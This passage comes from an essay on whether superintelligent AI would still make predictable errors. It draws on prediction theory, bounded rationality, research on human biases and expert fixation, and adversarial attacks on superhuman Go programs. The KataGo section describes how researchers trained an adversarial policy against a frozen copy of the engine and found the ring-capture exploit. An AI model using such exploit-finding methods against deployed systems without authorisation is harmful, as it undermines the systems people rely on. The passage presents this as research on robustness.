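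In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that every intelligent system has blind spots. Humans fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a being that doesn't see them. An AI that reaches human-like answers by a different process should have different blind spots. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program will misidentify the object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to features that humans can't see.

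This is evidence that capable systems can have blind spots, but it also shows why people have trouble predicting them. Researchers needed procedures to generate altered photographs that fool the program, because asking themselves which pictures they would find confusing would not have revealed them.

Critics of the ideal reasoner also have to do more than explain where the idea came from. Mathematicians developed much of early probability theory to analyse gambling, but it also describes the behaviour of gases. Similarly, a model of ideal human choice might describe a superintelligence well. To show that it doesn't, critics have to dispute its assumptions, such as that the AI would know everything relevant that we know, or that it could correct its own errors.

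### Asking what would remove the flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking at how an AI's makers built it and how it behaves. One way to apply this advice is to ask a person who predicts a flaw what change to the system would remove it. Someone who expected Deep Blue to overlook a draw slightly beyond its search limit could answer that it would have to search further. That answer identifies the kind of position where the flaw should appear and where a deeper search should fix it. Someone who insists that a machine will always lack imagination, whatever its design or behavior, can't give a useful answer, because the prediction comes from a story about machines rather than from facts about this one.

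A prediction based on the design can still be wrong. Kasparov had reasons to think a computer would not give up the pawn, but he underestimated how far Deep Blue could calculate. Evidence about behaviour also becomes less reliable when developers change the system, so anyone who relies on a known weakness should check that the latest version still has it.

People who claim that a system has no simple flaws should also have to explain what removed them. They might point to training that covered the relevant situations, or to tests in which the system found and corrected its own errors. Others can check these claims for a chess program or a chatbot. Nobody can yet inspect the design of a superintelligence or watch one at work, so both sides have to argue from existing systems and from mathematical results that apply to any agent.

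## What mathematical results guarantee and what they rule out

### Predicting with every possible program

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that has unlimited computing power but starts with no knowledge of the world. An unknown source sends it a sequence of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and it must predict each bit before it arrives. It considers every computer program that could be the source and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. When a new bit arrives, it discards every program that would have sent the other bit. It then uses the remaining programs to predict the next bit, counting each in proportion to its weight.

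Suppose there were only three possible programs. A 2-bit program sends 1 forever, a 3-bit program alternates 1 and 0, and a 4-bit program repeats 1, 1, 0. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the 4-bit program generates the actual sequence. All three start with a 1, so the predictor gets the first bit right. It gives the second bit a 5/7 chance of being 1. The bit is 1, which rules out the alternating program. The predictor then gives the third bit a 4/5 chance of being 1, but the bit is 0. Only the true program is left, so the predictor never makes another mistake.

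Similar reasoning works for the infinite list of all programs. Each wrong guess means that programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and the predictor discards them. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the shortest program for the source, known as the source's Kolmogorov complexity. After *K* wrong guesses no other program can be left, so the predictor makes at most *K* mistakes, however long the sequence is.

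Many sources are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster could give only probabilities. Let *q_t* be the true probability that bit number *t* is a 1, given the bits before it, and let *p_t* be the predictor's estimate. Solomonoff proved that

*Σ E[(p_t − q_t)²] ≤ cK*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity. If the source has no randomness, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most *K* ln 2, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693, which averages less than 0.07 per cent over a million forecasts.

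This strongly supports the idea that a good enough predictor eventually stops making predictable errors. But the theorem limits only the number of errors, not when they happen. The predictor starts with no information about the world, so most people could correct many of its early guesses. Errors can also come late. For example, a short program can output a billion 0s and then switch to 1s. By then the predictor will give another 0 a probability close to 1, and anyone who knows about the switch can predict the mistake.

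No computer can run Solomonoff's method, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever output its next bit. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied how the guarantee changes when a predictor only comes close to the ideal, as a trained language model might. They measured the predictor's shortfall in bits, averaged over all sources in proportion to their weights. If the average shortfall is at most *η*, the extra error on a source with weight *w* can be roughly as large as *η/w*. Since *w* is about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the source's complexity, the possible error grows exponentially with *K*.

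For example, suppose that a certain opening string of bits has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, but that one rare source always sends it. If we change the ideal predictor's next 10,000 forecasts after that opening to 50 per cent, each change adds at most one bit of loss, so the average added loss is at most 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. Hardly anyone would notice this in an overall score. But when the rare source is sending, the predictor does no better than a coin toss 10,000 times in a row, even if every bit is a 0.

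This is a real blind spot, and a child could see it. Li and Teng think results like this help explain why systems with excellent average scores can do badly in rare situations. They proved that near-perfect predictors with such flaws exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Their results also support adding more examples of important but rare situations to the training data, though developers can do this only for the situations they think of.

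### A market in mathematical statements

Solomonoff's predictor assumes unlimited computation, so it is a poor model of an agent that hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could in principle run. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, often long before anyone could prove or refute them.

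The reasoner treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader's running time can increase each day, but no faster than some fixed power of the day number *n*. A trader exploits the reasoner if its potential gains are unlimited while its potential losses are limited. For example, if the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each, risking only a small amount before the proof arrived.

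Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner can set its prices so that no such trader ever exploits it. Each day, their method adds traders to a pool, gives each a fixed budget, and searches for prices at which the pool as a whole gains almost nothing however the statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between.

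The reasoner simulates these traders and uses their trades to correct its estimates, much as outside traders correct share prices. If its estimates had a bias that a fast program could detect, a trader could keep making money from it, so the bias must eventually disappear. The proof requires either that the proportion of true statements approaches a fixed value or that the reasoner learns how earlier statements turned out before it prices the next one. The reasoner also learns sensible probabilities for questions it can't yet answer. For instance, if nobody can find a shortcut for calculating the distant digits of pi, it learns to give each a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

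This is the nearest thing in mathematics to a proof of epistemic efficiency for a reasoner with limited computing power, but it applies only in the long run. You could replace all the prices from the first million days with nonsense, such as one cent for "1 + 1 = 2", and the reasoner would still pass the test, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited number of days. No program can calculate how long the reasoner will take to become confident of each theorem. Such a program would let you tell which statements have proofs, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The result shows that a reasoner can eventually lose every bias that a fast observer could detect, but not that any particular AI has already done so.

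Some errors never disappear. Take the statement "the price of this statement on day *n* will be below 80 cents". If the price that day is 79.99 cents, the statement is true and each share is worth a dollar, but if the price is exactly 80 cents, the statement is false and the shares are worth nothing. The reasoner learns to set a price extremely close to 80 cents, but any price it chooses will be wrong by about 20 cents or about 80. The traders can't exploit this because they see prices only approximately. Somebody who could calculate the exact price in advance would know the direction of the error. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how sure you will be, at ten tomorrow, that you are less than 80 per cent sure.

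### A source that does the opposite

The same trick works against any predictor that a computer can run. The source contains a copy of the predictor, runs it to get the forecast, and sends the opposite bit. For example, if the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 on a tie, the source sends 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess is wrong.

| Bits so far | Forecast | Bit the source sends |
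|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, though most people would see after a few bits that the source was alternating. If an engineer taught the predictor to recognise alternation, a source built from the new version would send some other pattern, and the new version would be wrong every time too. Mathematicians call this way of constructing a source diagonalisation.

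Shane Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that such a source need be only slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats, because its program consists of the predictor's program and a short instruction to reverse each prediction. If the predictor's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the source might need 1,050. A simple predictor must therefore fail on some simple source. To learn every source up to a certain complexity, a predictor must itself be about that complex.

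The theorem doesn't prevent a very complex AI from predicting every simple source. A source built from a copy of an AI with a trillion-bit program might need about a trillion bits itself, and a person couldn't work out its output with pencil and paper. A simpler source might also defeat the AI, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one. A predictor can avoid being wrong every time by guessing at random, but the source can send whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor will do no better than a coin toss.

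Extra computing power can help a predictor. Legg describes a short program that eventually learns to predict any source that takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce its *n*th bit. It does this by running other programs. After 50 bits, it would have to run more than two quadrillion of them, for up to two quadrillion steps each. A predictor with vastly more time than a source can therefore learn to predict it, but would still fail to predict a source with enough time to run a copy of the predictor.

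Legg also proved that beyond a certain level of complexity, very powerful predictors exist, but no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's earlier result that any predictor this powerful must be complex. He estimates this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. The limit applies both to developers and to an AI trying to prove itself free of blind spots in this strong sense.

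Diagonalisation proves that every predictor a computer can run has some source that it fails to predict. The proof is much less help to a weaker observer who wants to predict or use those errors. The observer would need a working copy of the AI, enough computing power to run it, and control over something the AI was trying to predict. Casper's game with two boxes gave the predictor all three advantages. The weather and the stock market aren't determined by running a copy of their forecaster, but a rival AI company that stole the system might run it to decide what to do.

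### An agent that never tries the better option

Solomonoff's predictor receives the data that would correct it whatever it predicts, but an agent that acts can avoid the data that would prove it wrong. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It uses Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences of each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI also needs unlimited computing power, and its choices are the best possible given its starting beliefs.

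*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly such an agent can behave. For example, the agent might play a machine with two levers, where the left gives a reward of 0.3 per pull, the right gives 0.9, and no reward can exceed 1. The agent starts out 95 per cent sure that if it touches the right lever even once, it will receive nothing from then on. It therefore expects an average reward of at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per pull from the right lever, compared with 0.3 from the left, so it pulls the left one.

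The agent keeps pulling the left lever forever. Both of its theories about the right lever make the same predictions about the left one, so after a billion pulls it is still exactly 95 per cent sure. A bystander who has seen other people use the right lever can find the better move at once. Telling the agent may not help, because it may expect to hear the same advice whether or not the lever is dangerous, just as titotal's AI expected to see photographs of a round Earth whether or not the Earth was round.

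Leike and Hutter call a starting belief of this kind a dogmatic prior. They proved that one exists for any behaviour that a computer program can describe, and that the agent will stick to that behaviour as long as it doesn't expect the rewards to fall close to zero. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its dogmatic prior favours a rule that gets only every third bit right, so it does worse than random guessing. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because no threat of later punishment would deter it.

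They also showed that calling an agent optimal can mean very little. One common standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other way of behaving does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every way of behaving meets this standard, even doing nothing, because for each one, some imaginable environment rewards it and punishes everything else. No agent can avoid mistakes in every imaginable world, so a useful claim of efficiency has to be about the agent's actual world.

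The remedy is to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its theories at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. The agent at the levers would try the right-hand lever about one time in 20 and soon learn that it was harmless. But if that lever had really ended all future rewards, trying it would have been a disaster. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent with a better guarantee has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

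They consider dogmatic priors unnatural, and no developer would choose one on purpose, but a milder version could still arise in a trained system. If the system's early attempts at some approach all went badly, it might stop trying and never find out that it had since become good enough to succeed. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct this, because the agent at the levers already reasons perfectly but has no reason to collect the evidence.

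### When skipping a check is the right decision

Real agents also make errors because thinking takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a perfectly rational agent would have to choose the best action instantly, which is impossible except in trivial environments. A chess program that examined every possibility would eventually find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could try to work out how much thinking each decision deserves, but that also takes time.

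"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proposes a standard that a real machine can meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program running on the same hardware would do better overall in the same environment. The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each action, so the best program may sometimes act in ways that look foolish.

Suppose an AI plans deliveries for a warehouse and can check each address against a map for one cent of computing. One address in 100,000 contains an error that the check would catch, and each such error costs $50 to fix. The check would save an average of $50 ÷ 100,000, or a twentieth of a cent, per address, so the AI should skip it. Occasionally it will send a van to a street that doesn't exist, an error a worker could have caught by glancing at the label. Checking every address would still cost the company more than fixing these errors.

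In this case, an observer can predict both the kind of error and how often it will happen, but exploiting it is harder. If a prankster sent in enough false addresses to make one in 1,000 wrong, each check would save five cents on average, and the AI should start checking. It should also start if computing became 100 times cheaper, because a check would then cost less than it saved. An error that persists only because preventing it costs more than allowing it should disappear when that changes, provided the AI notices in time.

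Russell and Subramanian built bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks such as sorting mail. Nobody knows how to do the same for a general AI, so a real system might skip checks that it ought to make. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies similar ideas to today's AI agents, which have to decide what to do and how much computation, money and human attention to spend deciding. An agent that mistakes a hard decision for an easy one will spend too little effort on it, however well it reasons when it thinks carefully.

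### Searching with imperfect judgement

Extra plans never hurt an agent that judges them all correctly, but they can make an agent with imperfect judgement do worse. Suppose an agent considers one obvious plan, worth 10, and 1,000 odd plans, all worth 0. It estimates the obvious plan's value exactly, but its estimate for each odd plan is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Most of the odd plans will score between −4 and 4, but the highest of the 1,000 scores is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 13. The agent will choose that plan, which is worth 0, over the obvious plan.

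If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the best-looking odd plan will score only about 6.5 and the agent will choose the obvious one. The chance that it makes the wrong choice depends on both the number of odd plans and the quality of its judgement:

| Number of odd plans | Chance of a wrong choice, standard deviation 4 | Chance of a wrong choice, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.0003% |
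| 100 | 46% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 94% |

With the worse judgement, an agent that thinks of 10 unusual plans usually does the sensible thing, but one that thinks of 1,000 almost never does. Better judgement fixes this at 1,000 plans, but the agent fails again if it searches widely enough. If its judgement improved further, so that its errors had a standard deviation of 1, it could consider a billion unusual plans and still be practically certain to choose correctly.

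The decision analysts Smith and Winkler studied the general form of this problem in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than expected, because it often ranks first due to an error in its favor. In their simplest example, reproduced in the article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This expected shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a pattern that also holds in the 2007 correction to their figures.

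If an agent falls for this, you can predict that it will probably choose an odd plan, expect too much from it, and do worse than it would have with the obvious plan, even though you can't predict which odd plan it will choose. This doesn't contradict the proof that an observer can't predict the direction of a better-informed agent's errors, because that proof assumes the agent reasons correctly. An agent that reasons correctly allows for the noise in its own estimates. Suppose it knows that the true values of odd plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while its estimation errors have a standard deviation of 4. By Bayes' theorem, it should divide each estimate by 17, since 1² ÷ (1² + 4²) = 1/17. A score of 13 becomes about 0.8, so the agent chooses the obvious plan.

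The agent could also judge plans more carefully instead of looking for more. Suppose it has enough computing power for 4,000 judgements, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. If it uses them on 4,000 different odd plans, it will almost certainly choose one of those. If it judges 1,000 plans four times each and averages the results, the standard deviation falls to 2 and its chance of choosing wrongly falls to about one in 3,500. But averaging won't help if the agent overrates a plan for the same reason every time, perhaps because it has never seen a similar plan fail.

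## Whether abler people make fewer simple errors

Humans are the only general intelligences whose abilities and errors researchers have measured for decades. If intelligence removes simple errors, people who score well on tests of ability should make fewer of them. They do make some kinds of error less often, but they make other kinds about as often as low scorers do, and in a few situations more skilful people do worse.

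### Biases that intelligence does and doesn't reduce

Suppose a surgeon tells one group of patients that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate and another that it has a 10 per cent death rate. More of the first group will usually agree to it, although the two figures mean the same thing. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One was the sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Another was myside bias, which is judging evidence by whether it supports your own side. Abler people were also no less drawn to certainty, the preference that produces the Allais paradox.

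Ability did help with some other errors. Suppose a light turns red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, at random. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time, but many people guess red only about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Abler people were less likely to make this mistake. They were also less likely to accept a bad argument just because they agreed with its conclusion.

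The design of the experiment also matters. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, framing effects and several other classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. A patient who hears both the survival rate and the death rate can see that they match, but if she hears only the survival rate, nothing prompts her to work out the death rate, even though she easily could.

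The same article puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on tests of reasoning about probability and scientific evidence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Differences in intelligence would then account for only 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in performance. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) also note that tests of rationality correlate positively with tests of the ability to solve new problems. A few results point the other way. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) found a clear framing effect in people with a high working memory capacity but not in those with a low capacity, though they studied only 86 people, and a sample that small can easily mislead.

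Many of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population does, which weakens correlations. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between ability and accuracy in the whole population would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose ability scores are half as spread out. A weak correlation among students is therefore compatible with a stronger one across a wider range of ability.

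### Noticing that a check is needed

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Nearly everyone who makes this mistake could do the arithmetic needed to correct it, but they don't think to check.

The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people question the first answer that comes to mind. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that scores on the test helped predict people's biases even after they controlled for intelligence and other differences. They suggest that intelligence tests don't measure the tendency to settle for the answer that takes the least effort. People taking an intelligence test already know that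 every question needs thought, whereas in ordinary life they have to notice for themselves when a question needs it.

Abler people might also have fewer intuitive errors to correct. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* that abler people differ from others in their first, intuitive responses, and not only in how well or how often they deliberate. If so, an able person could avoid a mistake without checking for it, but could still err when a wrong intuition felt right.

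Knowing about biases does not solve this problem, partly because people tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people with greater cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot and, if anything, had a larger one. People who admitted to more bias were generally no better at avoiding it.

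*The New Yorker* reported this research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the researchers had twice said most biases become less common as ability rises. Their result was about how people see their own biases.

### When a good answer hides a better one

Experts can miss a better move because they already know a good one. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave 34 strong chess players a position and unlimited time to find the shortest win. White could win in five moves by a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which the king's own pieces block its escape, or in three moves by a less familiar route.

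All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The researchers moved a black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and showed the new position to the players who had found nothing shorter. All of them now found the win in three. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, predicted how many players of each strength would succeed with the original position.

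| Level of player | Found the shorter win | Other experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not reported separately |
| International Master | 50% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 59% |

The familiar solution, a smothered mate, lowered players' performance to about that of players rated some 600 points below them. Masters, for example, found the shorter win 18 per cent of the time when the smothered mate was also available, while players about 600 points weaker who saw only the version without it found the shorter win 13 per cent of the time. In an ordinary game, a player rated 600 points below their opponent would expect to score only about 3 per cent.

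*Why good thoughts block better ones*, a companion study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), used eye tracking to find out why. Players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had found. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains that once people recognise a situation, their knowledge of it directs their attention to the features that fit that knowledge. The effect also lasted after the smothered mate was removed. Players who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the new version, while similar players who had not took 37.

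Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts chose it. Choosing a good move instead of the best one tends to do little harm, since a player who mates in five moves instead of three still wins.

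These experiments give only limited support to the idea that a weaker observer could correct an expert. Bilalić and his colleagues also showed the original position to several players below Candidate Master level, and all of them missed the shorter win. The twelve experts knew the answer but greatly underestimated how often others would miss it. The psychologists could foresee the failures because they had built the position around a known weakness in human attention.

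Greater skill reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. All six grandmasters found the shorter win, but in a later experiment with a harder problem, one of five grandmasters and all seven of the weaker experts failed.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, the small lumps that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it on the same task either, so expertise did not cause the radiologists to miss it.

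Expertise did seem to make fingerprint analysts worse at noticing things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. They think this is probably a sign of skill, because experts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them compare prints. By that reasoning, an analyst who matches the prints correctly but misses the gorilla hasn't failed at anything she was trying to do.

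A radiologist who overlooks a tumour while searching for something else has made a simple error. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) identified five papers on this kind of failure in radiology. In some, the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, radiologists who have noticed one abnormality may be less likely to notice others, much as the chess players missed the second mate after finding the first.

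Trafton Drew told the University of Utah that many errors in radiology are visible in retrospect. After a patient falls ill, a doctor can look back at an old scan and see the nodule that a colleague missed. But the second doctor already knows that something is there.

### Chess endings with known answers

Researchers can count mistakes exactly in chess endings, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with six or fewer pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these results to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

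Stronger players blundered less overall, but the position mattered more than the player. The researchers measured its danger by the share *β* of legal moves that were blunders. A simple formula fitted the results fairly well:

*chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)*.

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives the amateurs a 6 per cent chance of blundering and the top players a 1 per cent chance. If nine-tenths are blunders, the chances rise to 38 and 8 per cent. So a top player in a very dangerous position is more likely to blunder than an amateur in a moderately dangerous one.

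Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to tell blunders from sound decisions, using equal numbers of each. It was right 75 per cent of the time when given the difficulty of the position, but 55 per cent of the time when given only the players' ratings. Chess players predicted blunders less well than the program. In an online quiz, 720 people guessed which of two positions had led to a blunder and were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program.

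Most surprisingly, stronger players blundered *more* often than weaker ones in several common positions. In these positions, the player had a certain win and could do no worse than draw, so they had no reason to give up the win on purpose. These are good examples of blind spots, and a weaker player might well have seen the better move.

These positions are also exceptions, and they come from online games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. Anderson and colleagues found them using tables of perfect answers and thousands of games that had reached exactly the same position. Noticing that strong players sometimes make silly moves would not have been enough to identify them. The study doesn't explain them, but strong players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails there.

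### Eminent scientists with strange beliefs

People who doubt that intelligence prevents foolishness often point to famous scientists. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, believed in ghosts. A fraudulent psychic fooled Pierre Curie, who pioneered research on radioactivity. The inventor Nikola Tesla denied that electrons exist. Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, has defended psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, became a creationist late in life. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy and on hidden numbers in the Bible, though these seemed less foolish in his day.

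These examples, like the silly chatbot answers that users share, show that such things happen but not how often. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 eminent scientists believe in ghosts, compared with 30 per cent of the public. The scientists would be 30 times less likely to believe, but somebody could still list 100 believers among them. If they believed at the same rate as the public, there would be 3,000 names to choose from, but a list of the six best examples would look much the same.

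To find how common strange beliefs are, researchers have to ask everyone in a sample, including people who hold none. In a 2009 survey by the Pew Research Center, 2 per cent of scientists said that living things have always existed in their present form, compared with 31 per cent of the American public. This gives a very different impression from the list of names, though scientists have also studied more of the evidence, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of intelligence alone.

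### From people to a superintelligence

The human evidence shows that general intelligence doesn't automatically remove every simple error. It's much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, whose lead over humans would be far larger than the differences between the people in these studies. Even small differences in skill sometimes have large effects. Candidate Masters and grandmasters differ by about 400 rating points, yet none of the Candidate Masters and all of the grandmasters found the mate in three. Anyone who had studied only the Candidate Masters would have been wrong to conclude that the flaw was permanent.

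The framing effect is harder to dismiss this way, because if ability makes no difference to it when people see only one version of a problem, there is no trend to extend to higher levels of ability. A superintelligence might still avoid the effect by restating every important problem in several ways before answering. People can do this too, but it takes time and they rarely see the need, whereas a fast AI could do it routinely.

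Some human errors also have causes that an AI may not share. People can attend to only a few things at once, get tired, and care about which side wins an argument. These causes don't affect the tables of perfect play for chess endings, which contain no blunders, even in dangerous positions. But the tables are free of blunders because the endings were calculated completely, which nobody can do for medicine or politics.

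Fixation on a familiar answer could carry over to AI more easily, since it comes from learning to recognise patterns, which is also how many AI systems learn. The psychologists' method might help. They blocked the smothered mate by moving one bishop, and an AI could similarly rule out its favourite plan and search for the best alternative. It could do this far more often than a person could, but it would still have to decide which of its good plans to recheck.

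An AI may also have weaknesses that no human has. For example, tiny changes to a photograph can fool image-recognition programs. Psychologists discovered human biases by testing thousands of people, and they could often guess where to look because they had the same biases themselves. Researchers who test an AI can rely less on their own biases as a guide.

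## Superhuman Go and chess programs that still blunder

If researchers can't find an AI's weaknesses by thinking about human weaknesses, they can train another program to look for them. They have done this most thoroughly with Go and chess, where the best programs have been far stronger than people for years.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones survives as long as it touches an empty point, which players call a liberty. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

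### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a free Go program that combines a neural network with search, as its creator explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network takes a position, lists promising moves, and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search tries those moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and continues from there. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. If the network rates a move highly but the move loses a group three turns later, the search will often find the loss and choose a different move.

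KataGo learns by playing against itself. The network and search together play better than the network alone, so Wu trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose. A better network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Because KataGo plays both sides, it trains mostly on positions that arise from its own style of play.

### An opponent trained to make it lose

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well in general. This kind of strategy is called an adversarial policy. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they couldn't see the learned numbers inside it. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It started against early, weaker versions and moved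 on to stronger ones as it began to win.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by luring KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while behind on points, and it won 99.9 per cent of games. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that the scoring rules counted stones that players would normally treat as already captured, and argued that the adversary would have lost under realistic scoring. KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games, so it did make a mistake, but not one that would matter in most human games.

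Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

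The adversary wins these games by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a group of its own stones, KataGo surrounds them with a large ring, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring as its liberties run out. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

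The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single rating scale could describe all three, because ratings predict that whoever beats a stronger player will usually beat a weaker one too.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to make rings without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several other leading programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. The original adversary had trained only against KataGo and can be beaten by amateurs, but it still won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero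 and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

### Why a ring is hard for KataGo

Part of the explanation concerns eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. But some eyes are false, because the opponent can capture some of the stones around them. Players often use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. According to Wu, this rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, so such a group can survive with two eyes that both look false.

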